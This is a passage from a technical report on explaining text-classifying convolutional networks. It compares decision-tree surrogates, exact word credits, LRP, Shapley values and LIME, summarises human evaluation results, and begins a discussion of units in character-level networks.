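Here $q_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group. Impurity is zero when all the texts in a group belong to one class. Finally, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used validation texts to prune the trees and limit overfitting.

The ten texts from the purity example show how CART's choice of threshold differs from one set by purity. With six positive and four negative predictions, their impurity is 0.48. Splitting them at the purity threshold of 2.8 lowers the average impurity to 0.40, but a threshold between 3.2 and 3.9 lowers it to 0.34, so CART would choose the higher one. CART can also test the same filter again further down the tree with a different threshold, while the per-filter summary gives each filter only one.

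Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this for two tasks: separating positive from negative Amazon reviews, and sorting abstracts from the preprint site arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. For each task they trained a good network and a deliberately worse one. They trained the worse Amazon network for only one pass through the data, and the worse arXiv network on abstracts from only one narrow topic per subject. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and here are close to the share of matching answers.

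| Network | Network's F1 on correct labels | Trees' F1 on network's predictions | Nodes per tree | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, good | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5,535 and 5,537 | 38 and 45 |
| Amazon, worse | 0.81 | 0.82 | 6,405 and 6,369 | 40 and 40 |
| arXiv, good | 0.94 | 0.89 | 325 to 565 | 24 to 25 |
| arXiv, worse | 0.85 | 0.84 | 107 to 263 | 17 to 29 |

A fidelity of 0.85 means that the trees disagree with the good Amazon network on about 15% of reviews, which is more than the roughly 10% that the network gets wrong. The trees are therefore a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which are often the main reason people want an explanation.

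The trees are also complex. Each Amazon tree has almost 2,800 leaves, so the average leaf covers only about 36 of the 100,000 training reviews. Even the smallest tree for the good arXiv network has 163 leaves. A person can follow one path to see how a tree reached a single prediction, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also use the trees this way, but an Amazon tree is too large to read as a description of the whole model.

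### Why readable filters can still produce an unreadable decision

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the size of the trees reflects the complexity of the network. This is plausible for the difference between the two tasks, since single keywords often identify an abstract's subject, while many reviews mention both good and bad points. But the Amazon trees also learned from far more texts, and trees usually grow larger with more training data. The worse Amazon network doesn't fit the idea well either, since its trees were about 15% larger than the good network's even though it had learned less. Growing all the trees from the same number of texts would make the comparison fairer.

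Trees also represent sums poorly. Suppose a network has two filters and predicts "positive" whenever the first has the higher pooled value. That rule is easy to understand, but a tree can test only one filter at a time, so it approximates the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If the two values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a simple staircase with 10 leaves matches the rule 95% of the time. Reaching 99% takes 50 leaves. A large tree therefore shows that a network's decision doesn't reduce to a few tests of single filters, but the decision may still be simple.

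In a standard TextCNN, a tree isn't necessary, because the final layer already gives an exact formula for the decision. But that formula has one term per filter for each class. Someone who understood all 150 filters perfectly would still need to know how their values add up and which combinations occur in real texts. Good descriptions of the filters help people spot a filter that responds to something it shouldn't, but they don't make the whole decision easy to follow.

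*ERIC* (2020), which extracts logical rules from convolutional networks, attributes the usual trade-off between fidelity and explainability to the information lost when continuous values become discrete conditions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that simplified models with high fidelity often become too complex to read. It suggests choosing the model that minimises an adjustable weighted combination of unfaithfulness and complexity. For text CNNs, a graph of fidelity against tree size would be more informative than one large tree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) compares methods using trees of only 31 nodes, small enough for a person to study.

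The trade-off is more severe for some tasks than for others. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, extracted rules from recurrent networks. For a network that identifies sepsis from hospital discharge notes, 16 rules reached a fidelity of 97.9%, partly because 70% of the notes for septic patients mention sepsis directly. When the network had to use other notes, where direct mentions are much rarer, 196 rules reached only 77.3%. For sentiment in film reviews, 87 rules reached 80.2%.

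Short rules can also be readable but useless. A rival method described the same sentiment network with ten one-word rules, including that *the* means negative and *a* means positive. Their fidelity was 70.3%.

Sushil and colleagues also warn that a simplified model can produce the same output as the original but compute it differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's trees are somewhat less prone to this because they use the network's pooled values, but they can still combine those values in ways the network does not.

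### Replacing units with their descriptions

A stricter test replaces units with predictions made from their descriptions and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They approximated the layer with 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active at a time. One language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each unit, and another predicted from those sentences how active the units would be in new texts.

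Using the predicted values did about as much damage as setting the layer's output to zero, mainly because too many inactive units were predicted to be active. The predictions correctly identified inactive units only about 80% of the time, which would leave more than 6,000 units wrongly active. Even at 99%, about ten times too many units would be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a description has to identify the contexts where a unit stays inactive as well as those where it responds.

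This supports including negative n-grams in the summary of a text filter. False alarms are especially harmful with max-pooling, because one wrongly predicted high score is enough to change the pooled value, and a long review contains many n-grams that could produce one.

The same experiment would be much easier with a text CNN. A person or a language model could predict each filter's pooled values from its summary alone, and the network's existing final layer could compute the class from those predictions. That layer should stay fixed, because retraining it could hide errors in the summaries, just as Libovický's new classifier could make up for differences between the rules and the network.

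Training the reader of the descriptions can cause a similar problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes a target model's internal activity in words and a second reconstructs the activity from that description. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also contain false claims about the text the target model was processing, and further training doesn't make those claims less frequent.

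## Explaining a single prediction

Jacovi and colleagues explain a single prediction by taking the pooled n-grams, dropping those that score below their filters' thresholds, and showing the slot scores of the rest. They also mark n-grams that would have met the threshold if a strongly negative word hadn't lowered their score.

One of their examples is a complaint that the ten-filter electronics network classified as negative. It begins "this product sucked was not loud at all" and continues "lights did n't work overall a bad product". The table shows what each filter pooled. Padding is the filler the network adds at the ends of a text.

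| Filter | Class identity | Pooled n-gram | Slot scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | product sucked was | 0.12, 2.05, 0.10 | 2.27 |
| 1 | positive | overall a bad | 2.53, 1.40, -1.16 | 2.77 |
| 2 | negative | lights did n't | -0.33, 1.12, 1.63 | 2.42 |
| 3 | negative | (padding) this product | -0.20, 1.43, 0.51 | 1.74 |
| 4 | negative | did n't work | 1.21, 0.97, 2.65 | 4.83 |
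| 5 | negative | sucked was not | 0.98, 0.59, 1.32 | 2.89 |
| 6 | positive | work overall a | -0.25, 4.05, -0.21 | 3.59 |
| 7 | negative | was not loud | -0.33, 2.85, 0.52 | 3.04 |
| 8 | negative | a bad product | -0.45, 3.08, 1.32 | 3.95 |
| 9 | positive | (padding) (padding) this | 0.38, 0.15, 1.66 | 2.19 |

Jacovi and colleagues use bold for n-grams that pass their filter's threshold. In this review they bold at least three phrases, "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product". All three come from filters for the negative class and make a sensible explanation. "Was not loud" scores higher than "sucked was not" but apparently fell short of its own filter's threshold.

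The slot scores show how much each word contributes to a phrase's score. *Bad* supplies 3.08 of the 3.95 points for "a bad product", as one would expect. In "did n't work", *work* supplies more than half of the score, but it would look like strange evidence for a complaint if the explanation showed it alone.

"Overall a bad" is a candidate for the negation mark. In a filter for the positive class, *overall* and *a* together score 3.93, and *bad* lowers the total to 2.77. If the filter's threshold lies between the two, *bad* kept the phrase from passing. A negative word can also keep a phrase from being pooled, so a complete search has to score every n-gram in the text, which is only about 200 scores for this review.

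The threshold is especially useful when filters for opposite classes pool the same phrase. In the favourable review quoted earlier, which ends with "offers good protection", a phrase ending in "fits perfectly" scored 4.12 from a positive filter and 0.92 from a negative one. A full stop followed by "very well" scored 5.78 from a positive filter and 1.41 from a negative one. Without thresholds, the explanation would list both phrases as evidence for both classes.

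### Giving every word its share

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. With a single linear layer after pooling, one can calculate by how much, and even divide the influence among words, by writing each pooled value as its slot scores:

$$z_k = \gamma_k + \sum_{j:\,p_j>0} W_{kj}\Big(\beta_j + \sum_{s} v_{js}\Big)$$

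where $v_{js}$ is the score of the word in slot $s$ of the n-gram that filter $j$ pooled, and $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$ are the biases of the filter and the class. A word's credit for class $k$ is the sum of $W_{kj}v_{js}$ over all the slots it fills in pooled n-grams. Together with the biases, these credits add up exactly to the class score.

Jacovi and colleagues don't publish the final layer's weights for the complaint, so we assume that each point of a filter's pooled score adds one point to its class, and that there are no biases. The negative filters then contribute 18.87 points and the positive filters 10.82, a margin of 8.05. The three bold phrases alone contribute 11.67, more than all four positive filters combined. Dividing the margin among the words gives the following credits.

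| Word | Credit towards "negative" |
|---|---|
| bad | 4.24 |
| not | 4.17 |
| work | 2.90 |
| n't | 2.60 |
| did | 2.33 |
| product (twice) | 1.71 |
| sucked | -1.07 |
| a | -1.64 |
| overall | -6.58 |
| all other words and padding | -0.61 |

The word with the largest credit is *overall*, which counts towards positive. The bold phrases don't show this. The size of the credit depends on the assumed weights, but its sign doesn't, because both filters that pooled *overall* have a positive class identity and gave the word a positive score. Perhaps many happy customers write "overall a great product". The sign for *sucked* is less certain, because one positive and one negative filter pooled it and different weights could reverse the result.

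The thresholded explanation gives good reasons for the decision but leaves out much of what led to it. Someone who wants to know why the network called this review negative may not need to know about *overall*, but someone checking the network for faults does.

Cheng and colleagues also multiply weights by pooled values, but they divide the result among an n-gram's words in proportion to the slot scores:

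$$\text{share}_s = \frac{v_s}{\sum_{s'} v_{s'}}$$

If the slot scores sum to very nearly zero, every word gets an equal share instead. The shares become large when the scores nearly cancel. With scores of 3, -2.9 and 0, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 30, -29 and 0. This is harmless if the filter has no bias, because multiplying the shares by the pooled value of 0.1 gives back 3, -2.9 and 0. With a bias of 1, the pooled value is 1.1, so the first two words receive 33 and -31.9 before weighting. Listing the bias separately, as in the formula for $z_k$, avoids the problem.

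The method can also count a phrase twice. It gives credit to every n-gram whose score equals the filter's maximum, so if a review repeats a complaint word for word, both copies get full credit for a value that the network used only once.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from image recognition, extends this kind of accounting to networks with any number of layers. It starts with the score of one class and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs according to how much each of them contributed. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, brought it to text with the rule

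$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + s_j/n}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + s_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} + \frac{b_j}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight, and $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$, shared equally among its $n$ inputs. The term $s_j$ is 0.01 with the same sign as the unit's sum, and it prevents division by values near zero. At the max-pooling layer, all of a filter's relevance goes to the n-gram that produced its maximum value. A word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's entries.

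LRP needs all the weights and activations, but only one backward pass. *FIND* (2020), a system for debugging text classifiers, uses the same rule. Without a hidden layer, LRP gives the same word credits as the formula for $z_k$, apart from the small stabilising term and the way it spreads the biases over the inputs. The slot scores are simpler and equally exact, so there is little reason to use LRP in that case.

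Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared length of the gradient with respect to its embedding. Their CNN had 800 two-word filters and sorted messages from 20 newsgroups with 80.2% accuracy. They deleted words from 4,963 test messages, starting with the most relevant. For messages that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and slowest with random deletion. For misclassified messages, they deleted the words that LRP had scored lowest for the true class, and accuracy rose.

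The second result is a real advantage of LRP. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, so its scores can't be negative and can't identify words that count against a class. In a message about space, LRP gave *ride* strongly negative relevance for every class tested except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis highlighted it as positive.

However, the deletion test also favours LRP. Arras and colleagues deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero, which removes exactly that word's slot scores from the pooled n-grams. LRP measures those same scores in a network like theirs. The effect of deleting words can differ from their LRP scores only when a deletion causes a filter to pool another n-gram or when several deletions interact.

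Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, start the calculation from the class score before softmax. That score can be negative, which matters for a problem that Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze raise. If four inputs contribute -3, 2, 1 and -1 to a unit, dividing each by the total of -1 gives 3, -2, -1 and 1, so the input that lowered the total most now seems to support it most. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze instead divide by the sum of the absolute values, which preserves the signs and gives -0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and -0.14.

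But the signs are wrong only if one multiplies these ratios by a positive number, such as a probability. Multiplying them by the class score of -1 restores the original -3, 2, 1 and -1. Under the absolute-value rule, the four ratios add up to -0.14 instead of 1, so the credits no longer sum to the score.

For networks with softmax, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze make a more useful adjustment by subtracting an n-gram's average contribution to the other classes from its contribution to the class of interest. In one product review, "great" contributed slightly more to the positive class (0.082) than "great pocket pc" did (0.079). But the longer phrase counted more heavily against the negative class, so its adjusted contribution was larger, at 0.192 compared with 0.179 for "great".

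### Shapley values and duplicate filters

Weight times pooled value compares each filter with a filter that found nothing. Another possible comparison is with the filter's average over many texts. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* does this with Shapley values, which come from the problem of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The filters are the players here:

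$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big(E[f \mid p_{S \cup \{j\}}] - E[f \mid p_S]\Big)$$

$F$ is the set of all filters, and $E[f \mid p_S]$ is the expected output when only the pooled values of the filters in $S$ are known. If a text's pooled values are revealed one at a time, each can change the expected output. A filter's Shapley value is the change from revealing its pooled value, averaged over all possible orders. Computing it requires a set of reference texts and the ability to run the layers after pooling.

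Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute at around 100 features, and treating every vocabulary word as a feature would give thousands. Using filters as the features reduces the number to 150 in the paper's network, which has 50 filters for each width of one, two and three words. This is still too many for exact computation, so a sampling method estimates the values. The paper also makes the usual simplification of averaging over the unknown feature values as if they were independent of the known ones.

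With that simplification, sampling isn't even necessary for this network. It has one linear layer followed by a sigmoid, the function that turns a single score into a probability. The paper gives "no problems" a value of 1.192, and no contribution to a probability can exceed 1, so the explanation must concern the score before the sigmoid. That score is linear in the pooled values, and the long formula shrinks to

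$$\phi_j = W_j\,(p_j - \bar{p}_j)$$

where $\bar{p}_j$ is the filter's average pooled value. In the ten-text example used earlier to set a threshold, the average is 2.53. With a weight of 1, a pooled value of 1.2 has a direct contribution of 1.2 but a Shapley value of -1.33. The thresholding procedure would drop it altogether.

A negative Shapley value can mean either that a filter for the negative class responded strongly or that a filter for the positive class responded less than usual. For an angry television review, the paper's list of negative n-grams includes "be unusable" and "the bloody thing", but also "a digital channel" and "half an hour". Perhaps the last two are just the n-grams that scored highest on some positive filters, with scores that were still lower than usual. Printing the sign of each filter's weight next to the n-gram would show which meaning applies.

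Lists of filters are also repetitive. In one favourable review, seven of the ten highest values belong to "extremely pleased", "am extremely pleased" or "extremely pleased with". The paper first adds up the values of identical n-grams, then merges overlapping n-grams and adds their values, which gives "am extremely pleased with" a total of 3.749. These sums are valid because Shapley values are additive, and they show that this phrase contributed more than twice as much as the next one.

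Merging n-grams can make an explanation less clear. The paper's results include "good the picture ease of", which runs from the end of one statement into the next, and "erratic and would not stay with", whose value of -1.178 doesn't show which words produced it. It helps to keep the separate n-grams available beneath each merged phrase.

The paper attributes the repetition to duplicate filters. It looks for duplicates by measuring, for every pair of filters, the highest cosine similarity between any two $k$-slot segments of their weights. With $k=1$, most pairs had low similarity and only a few exceeded 0.6. But filters with quite different weights can still select the same phrase. Even if each of the 50 two-word filters selected one of that review's roughly 105 word pairs at random, we would expect about a dozen pairs of filters to select the same one. It therefore makes sense to merge repeated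 n-grams in an explanation, but the repetition is weak evidence that the filters are redundant.

### Networks with a hidden layer

If there is a hidden layer after pooling, a filter has no fixed weight for a class, but it still has a local weight for a particular text. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the derivative of the class score with respect to each pooled value gives that weight exactly. According to *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Gholizadeh and Zhou, 2021), the method in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* maps such local weights back through the pooling layer to n-grams.

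Grad-CAM-Text, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted from an image method, uses the same derivatives but keeps only the positive ones:

$$E_{jk} = \max\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial p_j},\,0\right) p_j, \qquad E_k(w) = \sum_{j:\,w \in N_j} E_{jk}$$

$E_{jk}$ is the effect of filter $j$ on class $k$, and $N_j$ is the n-gram that the filter pooled. Every word in $N_j$ receives the full effect, which is not divided according to slot scores. The method then selects the non-overlapping pooled n-grams whose words have the highest total. This total favours long n-grams, because each additional word can only add to it. To find evidence against the class, the method replaces the maximum with a minimum and takes the absolute value.

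A more specialised option is to build the explanation into the network. Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020), in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, place a deconvolution layer after pooling, which maps the features back to one vector $\mathbf{x}_m$ per word position. Two further layers then compute the class. An earlier measure, text deconvolution saliency, simply adds up the entries of each vector:

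$$\mathrm{TDS}(m) = \sum_{d} x_{md}$$

This gives one number per word, however many classes there are. In a speech by Donald Trump that the network attributed correctly, *poverty* had high saliency. But Trump used the word less than other presidents did, and it was much more typical of Lyndon Johnson. The measure correctly identified *poverty* as important but didn't show which president the word was evidence for.

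The weighted version passes each word's vector through the final layers by itself:

$$\mathrm{wTDS}(m) = \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{C}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{A}_m\mathbf{x}_m)$$

$\mathbf{A}_m$ contains the first layer's weights for position $m$, $\mathbf{C}$ contains the last layer's weights, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are biases. The result is one number per class, and *poverty* now has a small negative value for Trump.

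These numbers don't add up to the class score, because the network adds all the words' contributions together before applying ReLU. Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of -1 and two words each contribute 0.8 to it. Either word alone leaves the unit at zero, but together they bring it to 0.6. The weighted measure would attribute none of that 0.6 to either word. It also requires a fixed text length and a network built with the extra layer, so it can't be used on an already trained TextCNN.

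### Removing words and phrases

All the methods so far divide up a calculation that the network has already done. LIME, a widely used method that works with any classifier, instead runs the network on many altered copies of the text with some words removed. It then fits a linear model to the network's answers:

$$g(x') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x'_i$$

where $x'_i$ is 1 if the copy contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $w_i$ is the word's importance. LIME needs nothing from the network except its outputs, but it needs many of them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 copies per text.

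When a word is removed from a text CNN's input, filters may pool other n-grams instead, and words that were apart become neighbours. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze found that LIME gave a low score to *can* in one sentence although no filter had pooled the word. They treat this as a slight inaccuracy in LIME, but the score could also correctly reflect the effect of deleting *can*, since the deletion creates new n-grams.

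The small network from the beginning of the report shows how much the methods' results can differ. Using both filters, it classifies "not very good" as negative, with a score of 1 for that class. The deletion column shows how much the score drops after removing one word and closing the gap. LIME's coefficients would combine many such changes.

| Word | Weight times slot score | Deletion | Squared gradient | Grad-CAM-Text |
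|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| very | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 3 |
| good | -1.5 | -2 | 0.56 | 0 |

Only the credits in the first column add up to the score of 1. The squared gradient makes *good* look like modest evidence for a negative classification. Grad-CAM-Text gives *very* as much credit as *not*, because the same filter pooled both words.

Removal also works with whole phrases. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze call an n-gram necessary if switching off all the filters that pooled it changes the predicted class. A set of supporting n-grams is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when every other supporting n-gram is switched off and all the opposing ones are left on. They search for a small sufficient set by removing n-grams one at a time, starting with the weakest.

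With one linear layer and two classes, finding the necessary and sufficient n-grams requires no search. An n-gram is necessary if its contribution is larger than the whole margin. The smallest sufficient set consists of the n-grams with the largest contributions, taken in order until their total exceeds the opposing side's. In the complaint about the product that wasn't loud, again with equal weights, the margin is 8.05 and the largest phrase contributes 4.83, so no single phrase is necessary. "Did n't work", "a bad product" and "was not loud" are sufficient together, because they contribute 11.82 points and the opposing side has 10.82.

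This kind of explanation is good for exposing mistakes. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze wrote "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as a positive sentence, but a sentiment network trained on only 2,250 sentences classified it as negative. The word *not* was both necessary and sufficient for that prediction, and when they removed it, the network predicted positive.

The same calculation could explain why the quality filter in *Minerva* accepted a text that leaked the answer. The filter gave the text a 0.829 probability of being "good", which corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.829/0.171) = 1.58$. Any n-gram whose convolutional filters added more than 1.58 points in favour of "good" was necessary for the mistake. The credits would also show whether the telltale words "the provided techniques" counted against the text.

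### What people could do with the explanations

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine methods on people: LIME, Grad-CAM-Text, explanations from their decision trees, and word and n-gram versions of LRP, DeepLIFT and random selection. DeepLIFT is similar to LRP but explains the difference from a reference input, here a text whose embeddings are all zero. The tree explanations list the n-grams whose filters the tree tested on its way to the prediction.

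The classifiers were the Amazon and arXiv networks described in the previous section. For the Amazon reviews, three of 367 crowdworkers answered each question. For the arXiv abstracts, one of 121 graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects answered each question. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if unsure.

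The tasks correspond to three uses of explanations:

- Exposing a weaker model: participants saw highlighted evidence from a good and a worse network that had predicted the same class, and chose the more reasonable one.
- Justifying a prediction: they saw up to three pieces of evidence without the text and guessed which class it belonged to. An answer was correct if it matched the network's confident prediction, even when the network was wrong.
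- Checking an uncertain prediction: they saw the predicted class and its probability with evidence for and against, and guessed the true class, again without the text.

| Method | Weaker model: Amazon | arXiv | Justifying: Amazon | arXiv | Uncertain: Amazon | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | -0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | -0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | -0.01 | 0.02 |
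| LIME | -0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | -0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | -0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | -0.02 | -0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | -0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | -0.03 | -0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | -0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | -0.05 | -0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | -0.11 |

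The methods differed most clearly in justifying predictions, where LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the trees did far better than the rest. LIME scored 0.64 on both datasets even for texts that the network had misclassified. Participants could evidently see why someone might choose the wrong class.

Evidence scores well on this task if it suggests the predicted class to a person, whether or not the network used it. Three phrases such as "a bad product" would score very well, while *overall* would score badly even though it may have influenced the prediction more than any other word in that review. LIME's high scores are therefore a reason to use it when an explanation has to make sense to people, but they don't show that it describes the network more accurately than LRP does.

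On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random at showing which network was weaker, and the participants hardly agreed. The results on arXiv were a little better when both networks classified the abstract correctly, with scores of 0.24 for n-gram LRP and 0.22 for n-gram DeepLIFT. Some judgements had little to do with the evidence. When two explanations were similar in quality, people preferred the one with more highlighted phrases, and some penalised highlights that ran across the end of a sentence.

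For uncertain predictions, nearly all the averages are close to zero. A participant who always repeated the network's answer with confidence would also have averaged zero, since half of those answers were wrong. N-gram LRP did best on arXiv with 0.17. In one case, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics, which included "derive policy gradients", failed to justify the prediction. That made it more useful to the participant, who confidently and correctly chose computer science.

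N-grams did better than single words for both LRP and DeepLIFT in the justification task, so context seems to help, but an n-gram can still be too short. A reviewer of some kitchen tongs complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand", and Grad-CAM-Text returned "comfortably in my hand" as evidence for a positive review. This may accurately describe what the network did, but anyone who saw only the fragment would misunderstand the review.

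Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left out the threshold method of Jacovi and colleagues because the networks in their study have a hidden layer. We therefore can't judge from their scores how well it would have done. Its output, a short list of pooled n-grams that favour a class, most resembles that of Grad-CAM-Text, so it would probably have scored well for justification.

### Choosing a method

For a standard TextCNN, I would start with the exact word credits, because they take almost no computation and account for the whole prediction.

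Thresholds can then shorten the displayed list, as long as the explanation also includes how much evidence was omitted on each side. If several filters pooled the same phrase, their contributions belong in one entry.

If the network has a hidden layer, local coefficients or LRP can replace the fixed weights. Either method should start from the score before softmax. With more than two classes, it is better to explain the difference between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score than to explain one score alone.

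The right method also depends on what the explanation is for. Necessary and sufficient n-grams show most directly what would have changed a decision. Shapley values are suited to explaining why a text scored higher or lower than a typical one. LIME has the best evidence behind it for showing users why a prediction is plausible, and its words should be highlighted in the full text. N-gram LRP is a reasonable choice for someone reviewing uncertain cases, though the measured benefit is small. When labelled texts are available, measuring accuracy on them is a better way to choose between two models than reading a few highlighted reviews.

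The amount of computation rarely determines which method to use for a network this small. Gholizadeh and Zhou rate gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and tracing filters back to n-grams as needing little compute, LIME as needing a lot, and Shapley values as needing too much to be practical. That last rating applies to Shapley values for words. A Shapley value for a filter takes only one multiplication if the network has one linear layer.

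Some people also train a CNN to imitate another model and then explain the CNN. Gholizadeh and Zhou did this for a support vector machine that classified Yelp reviews. The CNN agreed with the support vector machine on 93% of the 10,000 training reviews, but the influence of some words differed considerably between the two models. On a scale where each model's most influential word scores 1, *outrageous* scored 0.77 in the CNN and 0.28 in the support vector machine. When the original model is available, removing words from its input and observing the effect directly is safer.

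## Reading units in deeper and character-level networks

With a single layer of filters, slot scores divide a response exactly among the words that produced it. This stops working in the second layer, where a filter no longer receives word embeddings. Its input at each position is the list of first-layer responses after ReLU:

$$h_i = \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} \sum_j g_j^{(s)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F_{i+s-1,\,j})$$

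Here $g_j^{(s)}$ is the weight that slot $s$ gives to first-layer filter $j$. The sum still splits into slots, but each slot's score is now computed from a set of filter responses. First-layer windows overlap, so one word can affect several slots.

ReLU also makes a word's score depend on the words around it. The two-word filter from the discussion of negation outputs 2 for "not bad" and zero for "not good" and "very bad". If a second-layer filter gives that output a weight of 1, replacing *not* with *very* lowers the second-layer score by 2 before *bad* but doesn't change it before *good*. The highest-scoring n-gram therefore can't be found by choosing the best word for each slot separately.

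Listing the real text that most activates a unit still works, because it only requires running the network. But units in deeper layers cover longer stretches of text, so anyone reading the list has to work out which part of each stretch matters. With three-character filters, each extra layer adds two characters, so a unit in the fifth layer covers 11, or more if there is pooling between the layers.

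### Aligning units with repeated text

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, propose a way to do this for networks that read text one character at a time. A unit here is the output of one filter. Their method starts by averaging the unit's activation over the positions in each training sentence:

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l} A_u^l(s)$$

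$A_u^l(s)$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $l$ of sentence $s$, and $Z$ is the normalizer that turns the sum into an average. The candidate "concepts" come from the ten sentences with the highest averages. A parser splits each sentence into words and grammatical phrases, and another program splits the words into morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts. "John hit the balls" yields its four words, "the balls", "hit the balls", the whole sentence, and the morphemes *ball* and *s*.

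The method then repeats each candidate until the text is as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball". The candidate's degree of alignment is the unit's average activation on this artificial text. The three candidates with the highest alignment become the unit's concepts.

Na and colleagues applied the method to a classifier, VDCNN, and a translation model, ByteNet. VDCNN has four blocks of convolutional layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. They trained it separately on AG News (four news topics), DBpedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) and Yelp (positive and negative reviews). ByteNet's encoder has 15 layers of 1,024 units, and they used it on four datasets for translating English into German, French or Czech.

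Many of the results look sensible. Common concepts include *worst*, *awful* and "2 stars" for Yelp, and *film*, *ship* and *school* for DBpedia. One translation unit has the concepts *legal*, *law* and *legislative*, and another has *what*, *who* and *where*.

Na and colleagues take such groups as evidence that units capture shared meanings or grammatical roles, even though the networks see only characters. But the question words all begin with *wh*, and *legal* and *legislative* share their first three letters. A unit in the first block of the news classifier, with the concepts *1999*, *1969* and *1992*, may detect years or just the characters *19*. A deep unit in a translation model with the concepts *sure*, *know* and *aware* is better evidence, because those words have little spelling in common.

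*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* calls this approach concept search, because it starts from a unit and looks for what the unit has learned. Neuron search, which starts from a concept and looks for units that respond to it, is better suited to questions such as whether *Minerva*'s quality filter has a unit for phrases that reveal a leaked answer.

### Why not use the original sentences?

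Repeated text seems an odd choice, but Na and colleagues tried several alternatives, and all of them favoured long phrases.

One was pointwise mutual information, which compares how common a concept is in the unit's top sentences with how common it is in the whole corpus. A word that occurs in eight of the top ten texts and 5% of all texts is 16 times as common in the top ten as in the corpus. A long phrase that occurs only once in AG News's 120,000 training texts, in one of those top ten, is 12,000 times as common there, so it ranks much higher whether or not the unit responds to it.

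Another alternative was to replace a concept in the top sentences with meaningless characters and measure the drop in activation. Longer phrases tend to cause larger drops, because replacing "hit the ball" also removes *hit*. If a concept is instead scored by the average activation of all training sentences that contain it, a rare phrase may occur in only one sentence and receive that sentence's activation as its score. Feeding in each candidate without repeating it favours long candidates because they contain more material that could activate the unit.

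Repetition removes the advantage of length. Suppose a unit gives each word a fixed number of points, regardless of its neighbours. If word $i$ adds $c_i$ points and takes up $l_i$ characters including the space, a repeated phrase has the average activation

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i l_i} \le \max_i \frac{c_i}{l_i}$$

A phrase can then never score higher than its best word. If *worst* adds 12 points and nothing else affects the score, repeating *worst* gives an average of 2, and repeating "absolute worst place" gives 0.57. A phrase that ranks first is therefore fairly good evidence that the unit responds to a combination of words. A phrase that ranks second or third is weaker evidence, since it may rank there only because it contains the top-ranked word.

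The measure that replaces words with meaningless characters may still be worth keeping, because it uses real sentences. Comparing each drop with the effect of replacing an equally long stretch elsewhere in the sentence would reduce the measure's bias towards longer stretches.

### What repeated text can distort

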